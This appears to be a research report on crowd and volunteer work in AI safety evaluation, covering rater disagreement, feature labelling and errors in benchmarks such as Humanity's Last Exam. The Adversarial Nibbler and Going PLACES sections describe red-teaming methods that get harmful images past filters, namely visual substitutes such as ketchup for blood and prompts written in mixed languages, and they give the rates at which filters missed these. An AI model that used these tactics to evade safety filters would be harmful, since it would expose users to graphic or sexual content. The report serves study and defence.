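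Most projects use three to five raters per item, so the label for this reply would depend heavily on who they were. A majority of five raters would call it unsafe about 25% of the time if they came from a group in which 36% consider it unsafe, and 84% of the time if they came from a group in which 70% do. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and so few people rated it that the true gap between the groups could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points.

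The main analysis covers all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, using a multilevel model, a form of regression that accounts for each person rating many conversations and each conversation having many raters. Raters' backgrounds mattered mostly in combination, as the effects of race and gender depended on each other, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Every racial group responded to how severe the content was, and Indigenous and South Asian raters responded especially strongly. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so the finding for that group needs a larger sample.

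It is also hard to tell which groups agree most among themselves, because the answer depends on the measure. Latino raters agreed with each other more than other groups did when measured by a chance-corrected statistic, but White raters agreed more when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. A project that reported only one of these measures could mislead readers.

The crowd's majority label also conflicted with the label from Google's in-house safety experts on 34% of the 350 conversations, including 30% where the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The crowd was not necessarily wrong. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they are authorities on whether a reply breaks the rules but not on whether it offends people. Volunteers who applied their own standards would probably report fewer violations than the company's staff.

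The breadth of the label "unsafe" was part of the problem. Raters answered 16 questions about each reply, on topics from physical danger to brand promotion, and one "yes" meant the reply was labeled unsafe, so two people could agree on the overall label for unrelated reasons. Separate answers to narrower questions would be more useful to a researcher trying to fix the model.

### What other raters and filters miss

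Adversarial Nibbler is closer to a volunteer project. It invited the public to find innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. For example, a request for a sleeping horse in ketchup can produce what looks like a dead horse in blood. Participants could earn a place on a leaderboard and a chance to publish. In the first round, in 2023, 88 people submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and images, and one person supplied about 37% of the pairs (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Nibbler*).

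Five professional safety raters then checked each pair. Participants and raters could both give an image more than one tag.

| Type of harm | Tagged by participants | Tagged by at least two raters | Tagged by at least three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 792 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 267 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 22 | 3 |
| Hate and harassment | 36 | 14 | 4 |

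A majority vote would have removed almost every report of a stereotype. The raters seem to have been careful, since they gave the expected answer on 92% of the gold images. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds shape what they recognise as a stereotype, and believe the raters were less diverse than the participants. The task design may also have contributed, because participants saw up to 12 images for each prompt, whereas raters judged one at a time. Raters may therefore have missed biases that are visible only across several images, such as every fashion model being White.

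Automatic filters passed about 14% of the images that most raters considered unsafe, and 69% of the prompts that raters considered unsafe. Those prompts often used coded language or a visual substitute, such as ketchup for blood, which people recognized but the filters missed. These figures are not the filters' error rates in ordinary use, because participants submitted only pictures they already thought harmful.

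Hardly anyone in the first round was from Africa, so the organisers held events in Ghana and Nigeria for a second round. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) reports that this round added about 3,000 examples and that 83 of its 111 participants came from 14 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Some participants mixed English with local words, such as *damu*, Swahili for blood. Others flagged a picture of a cat's eye that would look harmless to most outsiders, because people in their area associate cats with witchcraft and the image could frighten children. But only about 3% of the prompts used an African language, so recruiting in a region does not guarantee much data in its languages.

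*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, reports 26,139 submissions from 524 students recruited through four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India. The universities were paid an average of $120 to $150 per participant, so these were not volunteers. Students in Ghana objected to a picture of Ga fishermen working on a Tuesday, which breaks a local taboo, and to one of a man waving with his left hand. In India, a participant asked for a picture of children greeting their elders with respect and got one of a handshake, but had expected the children to touch the elders' feet.

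ShieldGemma 2, a recent safety filter, rated 55.5% of the submitted images safe, partly because it checks only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, not taboos or stereotypes. But it also passed 85% of the images that students had labelled sexually explicit. Either the filter missed them or the students had a stricter standard, and we can't tell which without an independent panel.

The study also tested whether mixing languages gets prompts past text filters. About 39% of the prompts that one filter flagged in English got through when part of the text was in another language. But the reverse was almost as common. Of all the prompts tested, the filter flagged 2.1% only in English and 1.6% only in the mixed version. Mixing languages seems to make the filter inconsistent more than it reliably gets prompts through.

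Local contributors clearly noticed things that others would have missed, but a report that an image breaks a taboo is not enough to decide what the model should do. For example, most users would be puzzled if a model refused to draw fishermen on a Tuesday. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how models should handle such reports.

Volunteers may also be unable to take over the checking. Participants in projects on the platform that hosted Nibbler usually validate each other's work, but Quaye and colleagues thought it unethical to require people to look at more disturbing images, so they hired professionals. The follow-up study budgeted for a counsellor in the Indian state of Punjab, and about 39% of the students there used the service.

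### Too few raters per language

Even specialists can be hard to find in sufficient numbers. For *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used language models to create about two million safety prompts in 60 languages. Many came in matched pairs, one harmful and one benign, to test whether a model refuses the first and answers the second. The researchers asked safety experts who spoke the languages natively or fluently to check the labels, and received 15 sets of ratings containing 600 judgments across 11 languages.

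At least seven of those languages must have had only one set, and 49 had none. With only one rater, nobody can calculate kappa or tell whether an odd result comes from the prompts or the person. A volunteer project would need to recruit more than one rater in every language it covers, however many volunteers it has in total.

The results still give reason to doubt the benign labels. Raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones, often because they still considered a softened or fictional request harmful. Some of the refusals the study counts as errors may therefore be reasonable. The model GPT-OSS-20B refused 32% of the benign prompts in one part of the test. The ratings suggest that its true error rate is lower, but they don't show how much lower.

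### AI judges and human raters

An AI judge can rate every item in every language, but someone still has to choose its standard. Wan and colleagues gave eight automatic evaluators the same 1,040 replies, half from each of two versions of Meta's Llama model. The evaluators were a search for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions. All eight agreed on 928 replies. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that people had labelled harmful.

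The disagreements were large enough to change which model looked safer. By the human labels, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, which is no real difference. Llama 3 looked safer by one classifier's labels (4.4% and 1.9%) and more dangerous by those of OpenAI's moderation tool (3.5% and 7.7%). That tool was given only the replies, not the requests, and it often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, which is an error under any definition of harm.

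A GPT-4o judge given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer matched the human labels best, with a kappa of 0.81. Clear criteria probably help human raters too. But the human labels came from one annotator, who was also one of the researchers, so the study shows that a judge can follow one person's rule but doesn't show that it reflects the views of a diverse public. The annotator also could not always tell whether claims about unfamiliar countries were false.

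A better test would compare an AI judge with the full range of opinion in a varied panel. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people's answers, includes the 990 DICES conversations for this kind of comparison, with raters grouped by country, age, gender and education. A model that correctly predicted how raters split would be more useful than one that matched the majority, because researchers could use it to identify verdicts that depend on who is asked.

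### Noise or information

The older way to treat disagreement among raters is as noise around a correct answer, which voting or the Dawid-Skene model can remove. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) instead treats it as information about how people differ, and points out that a majority vote hides the opinions of groups with few raters, such as older adults.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that averaging ratings fails for offensive text about a particular group. Members of that group bear the harm and usually know most about it, but they may be a small fraction of the raters. The researchers therefore built a system that predicts which group a text targets and how that group's members would rate it. They accept that averaging works where the truth is clear, since a lone dissenter was probably not paying attention.

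Information about the raters improved the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 4, a model given only the text missed an individual's rating by 0.88 points on average. Adding either demographic details or answers to a short survey about the rater's experiences online reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. A volunteer project could therefore use the survey alone to get the same improvement as from demographic details, without asking about race or sexuality. But an error of 0.69 is still large, so the predictions are better for choosing which texts to show to more people than for replacing those people.

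A project can treat disagreement between raters as noise when they are answering a question of fact, such as whether code runs, or applying a written rule, such as whether a reply gives a private person's address. It can then use gold items, whose correct answers are known, to find the accurate raters and give them more weight. Disagreement about whom a reply offends or frightens is useful information, so the project should publish each rater's answer, with any background details the rater agrees to share.

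Even if a dataset keeps the raters' disagreement, a developer still has to decide whether the chatbot should give a reply. The developer might block a reply if a majority of any affected group considers it unsafe, or only if most people do. The data can show what each policy would block, but not which policy is right. Raters within a group also disagree. For example, 30% of the Black raters did not call the lynching reply unsafe.

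In practice, mistakes and sincere disagreement are mixed together, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate them. Homan and colleagues used unusually frequent disagreement with everyone else as one sign of an unreliable rater, even though their project was designed to preserve differences of opinion. They checked each flagged rater by hand before removing anyone, which reduces the risk of discarding an honest minority. A volunteer project could also show people some items again weeks later, since careless raters are more likely to change their answers than raters with settled opinions.

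## Experiments and platform data: people labelling features inside models

A feature label is easier to check than a judgement about harm, because it predicts when the feature will be active, which a computer can measure. If the label is "names of fruit", the feature should be active on "mango" and inactive on "Tuesday". The most direct trial of volunteers labelling features was Neuronpedia, an online game.

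### The Neuronpedia game

Johnny Lin, a software engineer, launched Neuronpedia as a game in the summer of 2023, hoping people would play it every day, like a crossword. Players needed no technical knowledge. The game showed them one neuron at a time from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, along with the text that activated it most strongly. They could vote for an existing description or write their own. Lin later added pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop.

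The game took its scoring method from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a project in which GPT-4 described every neuron in GPT-2. The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads the description and a passage of text, without seeing how active the neuron was.
2. It predicts the neuron's activity on each word, from 0 to 10.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity. A perfect match scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the activity score about 0.

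Suppose a neuron responds only to fruit. The table shows how two descriptions of it might score on one invented sentence, although real scores cover many passages.

| | She | ate | a | ripe | mango | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | |
| Predicted from "names of fruit" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0.98 |
| Predicted from "food and eating" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0.57 |

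Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 descriptions, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Two equally good writers would each beat the other about half the time, so a typical submission was probably about as good as GPT-4's.

Lin does not break the figure down by player or by neuron, and it could overstate or understate how well players do. Players could skip neurons they found hard, and they saw existing descriptions before writing their own, which made the existing ones easier to beat. But the count also includes beginners' failed attempts. A real project would keep only the best description of each neuron, and the best of several attempts would probably beat GPT-4 more than half the time.

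The GPT-4 descriptions that players had to beat were also weak. OpenAI called them imperfect, and *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that their average score was only about 0.15. One early player advised others that many neurons respond to very specific keywords or turns of phrase, whereas most automatic suggestions described vague topics or sentiments. People may not be able to beat newer models so easily.

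The players' votes are weaker evidence than the scores, because people voted after seeing what others had written. Some players worried that this would bias them. Lin showed earlier answers because near-duplicates such as "banana" and "bananas" would otherwise split the vote.

The main expense was checking the descriptions. Scoring each one cost about $0.24, which Lin paid himself, so he limited each player to three new descriptions a day, and later to ten. Keen players soon reached the limit. At that price, scoring 10,000 descriptions would cost $2,400, even with unpaid players.

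Lin closed the game in early 2024. He had hoped to use the players' descriptions to train a model that could explain neurons accurately, but decided that this served only part of one research question and that the site could help more researchers as a general tool. He did not give poor descriptions as a reason.

By March 2025, Lin was hosting more than 50 million explanations of features in 11 models. The players' 10,000 explanations would be 0.02% of that. Even if each had covered a different neuron, they would have described only about a quarter of the roughly 37,000 neurons in GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards. The game ran for less than a year with a daily limit, so a better-funded game could have collected more, but it is very unlikely that it would have collected 5,000 times as many.

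### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

The players mostly worked from the text that activated a neuron most strongly, and a label can fit all of that text and still be wrong. Suppose a neuron responds to all kinds of dogs, but most strongly to terriers. A player who sees only the top twenty examples might write "terriers", which misses the weaker activity on other dogs, or "animals", which includes cats and horses even though they don't activate the neuron. Both labels would score perfectly on a test that used the same twenty examples.

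Adding random text to the test catches only some of these errors. Choi and colleagues scored each description on the 20 strongest examples and five random passages. A label as broad as "nouns" would score poorly on the random passages, but five passages would rarely include a cat, so "animals" could still score well. The researchers found neurons with labels about the Bible that were also active on unrelated text.

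Some neurons have no single correct label. One visitor to Neuronpedia described a neuron in a comment as "a polysemantic mess", meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Players of the game asked for a way to list such meanings separately. *NeuronScope* (2026) automates this. One AI agent proposes broad explanations from the examples that activate the neuron most strongly. Other agents split these explanations into parts and group the parts into distinct meanings. A final agent revises each description according to how well it matches the neuron's activity.

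*Automating interpretability with agents* proposes that a correct explanation should account for most of a feature's activity, fit in one or two sentences, and hold up against attempts to disprove it with edge cases and weak examples. These aims can conflict, because two sentences may be too few to describe a neuron with five meanings. A project would then have to decide whether volunteers should leave some meanings out or write "no clear pattern".

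A label can perfectly predict when a feature is active without describing how the feature affects the model's output. A feature that is active on insults might make the model more likely to produce insults or more likely to refuse. An engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour needs to know which, and finding out requires someone to alter the feature's activity and observe the model's replies, because the text that activates the feature doesn't show its effect.

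### Testing labels on the full range of activity

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can check labels for neurons in two image-recognition networks without relying on the images that activate each neuron most. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a label and 15 images at a time, and selected the images that contained the concept. They did not have to guess how active the neuron was.

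The researchers then calculated the correlation between these judgments and the neuron's activity across 50,000 images:

score = average of (standardised activity × standardised judgment)

A judgment is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Standardising a value means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The score is high if the neuron tends to be active on images that contain the concept and inactive on the rest. The label "terriers" scores lower because the neuron is also active on other dogs, and "animals" scores lower because the neuron is inactive on cats.

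A direct calculation would be expensive, because judging each of the 50,000 images three times at $0.004 per judgment costs $600 for one label. A small random sample is cheaper but usually misses the concept. If 50 of the images show an ibex, a random sample of 180 will contain none of them about five times in six.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used SigLIP, an AI model that estimates how well a phrase describes an image, to predict which images contained the concept. They then gave the highest chance of selection to the images likely to affect the correlation most, but made a fifth of the draws at random in case SigLIP had missed something. To correct for the uneven sampling, they counted an image with 50 times the normal chance of selection one-fiftieth as much. This reduced the number of images needed about 13-fold.

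The savings came mainly from concepts that SigLIP already recognised. For about half the neurons in one network, SigLIP identified the concept almost perfectly, and guided sampling cut the average error in the score from 0.68 to 0.09. For roughly a tenth of them, SigLIP did little better than chance, and the error stayed at about 0.27. A volunteer project would probably get the least help with concepts that AI recognises poorly, where human judgment might be most useful.

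The second improvement was to combine the judgments using Bayes' theorem, under which a two-to-one vote is much weaker evidence than a unanimous one. If each worker errs 23% of the time and the starting estimate is a 5% chance that an image contains an ibex, two "yes" votes out of three raise that chance only to about 15%, while three raise it to 66%.

SigLIP can also supply the starting estimate. If it gives the image a 50% chance of showing an ibex, the same two-to-one vote raises the probability to 77%. The Bayesian method needed about a third as many ratings per image. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that the two methods together cut the cost about 40-fold.

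They used them to test 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels, made up of five automatic labelling methods applied to 100 neurons in each network. Several figures changed considerably between their 2025 preprint and the published version:

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of paid workers | 13% | 23% |
| Images per label | 90 | 180 |
| Raters per image | 2 | 3 |
| Total cost | $720 | $2,160 |
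| Estimated cost without the new methods | $108,000 | $90,000 |

Given the higher error rate, the earlier calculation about rare concepts looks optimistic. If three workers each err 23% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 13% of the time, even if their errors are independent. It therefore takes three workers to match the accuracy of one at the earlier rate.

The researchers accepted only workers with over 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, so these workers were not obviously careless. Yet their agreement was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.40 in a trial on ten neurons and only 0.19 and 0.27 in the main study. When three of the researchers rated images for the same ten neurons, their kappa was 0.77.

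Motivated volunteers might rate more like the researchers than like the paid workers, in which case fewer ratings would be needed. But the three researchers had designed the study, and their agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Some of the workers' disagreement also came from poor labels. For example, one automatic method sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters cannot identify in an image.

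### How good the labels were

Most of the labels were poor. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of about 0.2. Individual neurons varied. One that responded almost only to ibexes and mountain goats scored above 0.5, while another responded to both trains and invertebrates. Two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because those methods concentrate on the strongest examples and produce labels that are too specific.

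Linear Explanations ranked first in the study, but it may have had an advantage because SigLIP both produced its labels and supplied the starting estimates for the ratings. With a neutral starting estimate of 5% for every image, its average score fell to about 0.11, and its lead over the second-place method was no longer statistically significant in either network. A project that wants an independent human check should not let a related AI model influence the human score.

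A separate test partly supports the ranking. The researchers used labels from four methods to find neurons that could recognise kinds of object the network had not been trained to name. Linear Explanations did best on two image datasets and roughly tied for first on a third. This evidence is useful because it measures whether the labels help with a task and doesn't depend on raters.

The researchers also warn that ordinary raters may favour simple descriptions over complex ones that require specialist knowledge. For example, most people can recognise a bird in a picture, but few can recognise a particular species of warbler. If raters miss most of the warblers, an accurate label will score low, and "bird" may score higher. The researchers suggest recruiting experts for such labels. A volunteer project might find some among its contributors, as iNaturalist does, but it would need to identify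 them.

### People compared with machines

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce compared human and automatic labels. Four people first described a few neurons each. The researchers then chose the person whose descriptions scored best to describe 100 random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. This person, who was also an author of the study, could check a description's score and revise it, and made three attempts per neuron on average. The automatic system wrote 25 descriptions of each neuron and kept the highest-scoring one.

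On new text, the automatic descriptions had an average score of 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. The scoring model had been trained on machine-written descriptions, which may have given the automatic ones an advantage. But with a general-purpose model as the scorer, the automatic descriptions still averaged 0.38 and the human ones 0.34, and the automatic description scored higher for 65 neurons, so the first scorer's training probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

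Part of the machine's lead may come from having 25 attempts against the human's three. Choi and colleagues found that the best score rises as the system writes more descriptions, quickly at first and then more slowly. Twenty-five volunteers who each made one attempt might have closed the gap, though most would have been less skilled than this expert. Both scorers were language models, so it is also unclear which descriptions people would find more helpful. The researchers warn that their trained scorer could come to reward descriptions that people find harder to interpret.

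The difference in cost is much clearer. The automatic system described all 458,752 neurons of the main type in the model for about $0.046 each, including scoring, which is less than a fifth of what Lin paid to score one player's description. At 3.6 minutes per neuron, the human expert would have needed about 27,500 hours to cover them all, or nearly 14 years of full-time work.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, brought the cost down further. It estimated that labelling 1.5 million features would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on the language model used, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The group's paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, concludes that people cannot feasibly label so many features by hand. EleutherAI found that the automatic labels were similar to human ones, but the comparison is weak because it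 used human labels for only 35 features, all written by one of the researchers.

Much of the saving came from simpler tests:

- In detection, a language model sees five passages at a time and picks out those that should activate the feature according to its label. The passages include both strong and weak examples, as well as random ones that leave the feature inactive.
- In fuzzing, the passages have certain words marked, and the model decides whether the marks are on the words that activate the feature. Neuronpedia lists this as one of its scores. For comparison, it uses inactive passages with the same proportion of words marked at random.

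Both tests are simple enough for volunteers and cover weaker activity, which was mostly missing from the game's clues. Detection is almost the same task that Oikarinen and colleagues gave their paid workers, but with text instead of images.

Oikarinen and colleagues also measured when human ratings are worth collecting. SigLIP alone had an error only about 15% higher than their human study, which also used SigLIP. It was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label with a neutral starting estimate, even though SigLIP had helped choose the images for those ratings. A project that can collect fewer than 100 ratings per label would do better to use SigLIP alone. Between 100 and 1,000, combining human ratings with SigLIP's starting estimate worked best, and above 1,000, human ratings with a neutral estimate worked best. These thresholds come from images and one set of workers, so text features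 and volunteers would need to be tested separately.

All of these comparisons also used older AI models, mostly from 2024. Current models would probably do better against people.

### When the feature itself is the problem

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that the usual tests of feature labels mix up the quality of the explanation with how interpretable the feature is. Even an excellent writer may score badly on a neuron that responds to trains and invertebrates for no apparent reason. A leaderboard based on raw scores would therefore reward volunteers for choosing easy features.

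One solution is to leave labels out, as Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) did in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed people images that activated a neuron strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. People can do this only if they recognise some pattern in the first images, but they do not have to put it into words. Across more than 130,000 responses on nine models, none of the newer models was easier to interpret than one from almost a decade earlier.

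Language models seem to have a similar problem. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* notes that explanation scores fall sharply as the model under study gets larger. GPT-2 Small may therefore have been an unusually easy model to start with, and the success of Neuronpedia's players might not carry over to the models that matter most for safety.

In Choi and colleagues' study, neurons with low scores for the automatic descriptions also tended to have low scores for the human ones. Sending volunteers the features that machines cannot explain may therefore not help, because if a feature has no simple pattern, people will not find one either. Before building a platform for this work, a project could run a small test of whether people add anything by giving volunteers a few hundred low-scoring features.

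### Work that people could still do

The case for having volunteers write ordinary labels is weak, because machines write them at about the same quality for a few cents or less each. Having volunteers check a sample of the machine-written labels is more promising. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers made about 40 million classifications in its first phase. If each label needed 1,000 ratings, that many would cover 40,000 labels, fewer than one in a thousand of those on Neuronpedia in 2025.

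A random sample can be much smaller. If a project checked 400 labels and found that 20% were wrong, the true share would probably lie between 16% and 24%. Checking those labels would take 400,000 ratings, which would cost about $1,600 at the price Oikarinen and colleagues paid. Their workers spent about a second on each image, so the audit would take around 110 hours. Text takes longer to read and would cost more, but a funded research group could probably still afford paid workers. Volunteers would be more valuable for their specialist knowledge, or as an independent check on a company's claims about its own model.

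A random sample would also contain few of the features that matter most to alignment researchers. If engineers plan to use a feature to detect deception, they should check its label separately and thoroughly, including on text that only mentions deception, such as a crime novel.

People could also choose between candidate labels, but the automatic score is often enough to pick one. For one neuron in Choi and colleagues' study, five candidates scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86, so asking volunteers to choose would have added nothing. The highest-scoring label listed fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", while the others described things like technical terms or capital letters. Volunteers' opinions would be more useful when two labels have similar scores but one is easier to understand.

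Choi and colleagues suggest another task, in which people predict a feature's activity from its label to provide training data for a better scoring model. A volunteer would read the label and mark the words in a passage where they expected the feature to be active. Several people could mark the same passage independently, and a computer could compare their marks with the feature's real activity. If the scoring model predicted the activity well from a label but people did not, the label would probably mislead an engineer who relied on it.

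A computer can measure a feature's activity on any passage, so this task has an unusually good supply of known answers. But when a volunteer's answer differs from the measurement, either the volunteer or the label could be wrong, so the project would also need some features with trusted labels. OpenAI's project included "neuron puzzles" whose correct descriptions are known, and Choi and colleagues used 19 of them as examples for their system. Similar puzzles could serve as gold items for volunteers if some of them have a tempting wrong answer.

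## Audits: test questions and training data written by open calls

Unlike feature labels, most written questions and answers can't be checked by computer, so their quality depends on what the writers and reviewers know. Several projects have collected such material through open calls, and later audits of some of them give an idea of how many mistakes got through.

### Volunteers who wrote training data

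In 2023, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated conversations for OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, playing both the user and the assistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. About 5% of the messages were machine-written.

The organisers split the work into small tasks, so that a volunteer who left early did not leave a half-finished conversation behind:

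1. A volunteer writes an opening prompt.
2. Several others check it. If they consider it spam or unsuitable, the conversation ends there.
3. Other volunteers add replies, as the user or as the assistant.
4. Volunteers label the replies for spam, rule-breaking and quality.
5. Volunteers rank competing replies to the same message.

Writing prompts was so popular that a lottery was needed to choose which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the full dataset, 52,159 contained just an opening prompt, and only 10,968 were complete.

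Contributors earned points, and lost some if others voted their work down or marked it as spam. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints and negative labels they received, so a few moderators could find the worst accounts quickly.

Kilcher and colleagues later ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, on 74,781 messages. The 3,422 that volunteers or moderators had removed scored higher on average in all six categories than those they had kept. The average obscenity score, for example, was 2.0% for removed messages and 0.6% for kept ones. Moderation therefore removed some of the messages it should have, but this check could not detect factual errors in polite replies. Even the removed messages had low scores, and Kilcher and colleagues suggest that some were removed for factual errors or poor grammar.

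A small number of people supplied a large part of the data. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26, though the organisers recruited respondents through the project's chat server, which over-represents the most active people. Training on the conversations raised the model Falcon-40B's average score on a set of standard tests from 72.3 to 74.0, but Pythia-12B's score stayed at 60.3.

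Aya, a project led by the AI company Cohere, collected prompts and replies in languages underrepresented in most training data. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered contributors in 119 countries and 204,114 pairs of prompts and replies in 65 languages. Contributors could write a new pair, edit an existing one or rate someone else's edit, so each step was a review of the one before.

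This worked only where there were enough people. The median language had 15 contributors. In 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied everything, and in Zulu and in Sindhi, one person did all the writing and editing.

One person who didn't understand the format submitted 3,684 entries in English, Somali and Arabic, equivalent to almost 2% of the dataset. Each prompt was an extract from a text and each reply was the next part of it, with no instruction to continue the passage. Anyone who read this person's first twenty entries could have spotted the problem, so it makes sense for a project to review newcomers' early work before they submit thousands more entries.

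Halfway through the project, Aya's organisers introduced a quality score based on other contributors' ratings and encouraged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers soon became much longer. Reviewers tended to approve of longer entries, but the correlation was only 0.27, so the extra length is weak evidence that quality improved.

Some of these faults do little harm in training data if they are rare, because a model learns from many examples. A wrong answer key in a test is more harmful, because it marks every correct answer to that question wrong.

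### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 questions from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. By late 2024, leading models scored above 90% on popular older tests, so the organisers invited specialists worldwide to submit questions that models could not answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors could also become co-authors. They were therefore competing for rewards rather than volunteering, and most were researchers, professors or people with graduate degrees.

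The submission site first tested each question on several leading models. A question went on to human review only if the models failed it, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check.

This filter removes easy questions, but it also keeps nearly every question with a wrong answer key. These questions look hard because a model's correct answer does not match the key, and its wrong answers rarely repeat the writer's mistake.

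Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. If the models correctly answer 85% of the 950 sound questions, they miss about 143, which pass the filter along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. Questions with wrong keys then make up about 26% of the 193 that pass, compared with 5% of those submitted. About 19% of the questions pass in this example, roughly the share of attempts that passed in HLE. The 5% starting rate is an assumption.

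The problem gets worse as models improve. If they could answer 97% of the sound questions, only about 29 of those would pass the filter, and 64% of all the questions that passed would have wrong answer keys.

Human reviewers with graduate degrees therefore had to find the errors that the filter had concentrated. They scored each question against a set of criteria and suggested improvements, but they did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. The rule was practical, since even five minutes on each of 13,000 questions comes to more than 1,000 hours. However, a reviewer can't check an answer in five minutes if the question takes a specialist hours to solve.

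The prizes added to the risk, because a contributor gained nothing from a question that the models answered correctly and could keep rewording it until the models got it wrong. The rewording would sometimes make the question more ambiguous without making it harder.

### The 2025 audit and the organisers' reply

In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with its literature-search agent, Crow, and independent specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how one interpreted the question.

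One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting about a millisecond. The question is hard for a model mainly because the expected answer is a trick. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and that studies of the Earth's noble gases do not include it.

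FutureHouse blamed the errors in Humanity's Last Exam on the incentive to write questions that models fail. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also points to the few minutes reviewers had for each question.

An answer that conflicts with a published paper is not always wrong, because the paper may be mistaken or may describe different conditions. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing that its literature agent was useful. The organisers' own check is therefore valuable, because they had an interest in finding few errors. In a revised version of their paper, Phan and colleagues reported that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across all subjects, and with 18% in a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. With only one expert per question, the second figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's result.

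Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from how many experts review each question. A lone reviewer can misread a question or overlook a special case, so some of the 25% are probably the reviewers' errors rather than the writers'. But even by the organisers' figure, experts dispute roughly one answer in six or seven.

Both groups have since tried to fix the problem. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold, and the HLE organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they intend to keep updating.

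In 2026, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba released a corrected version of the whole benchmark. They verified 641 of the 2,500 questions without changes, revised 1,170 and listed 689 as still uncertain. A revision could concern the wording or the worked solution, so not all of the 1,170 necessarily had wrong answers. Seven leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the corrections. Models also helped with the checking, so a small part of this gain could come from changes that moved answers closer to what models tend to say.

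The time and money this work takes matter for any volunteer project. HLE's organisers paid nothing for questions apart from the prizes, but more than a quarter of the published questions remained uncertain even after specialists had spent months on them.

### Why outsiders cannot check specialist questions by voting

GPQA, a benchmark that Rein and colleagues published in 2024, shows that asking many educated volunteers to check each answer would be a poor substitute for using experts when the questions are specialised. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions, each with four options.

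According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in hindsight. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have given 25%.

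Suppose three such outsiders check an answer key, and the key passes if at least two of them choose its answer. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, at least two will choose the correct answer only 27% of the time. The check would reject nearly three-quarters of correct keys and approve about 12% of wrong ones.

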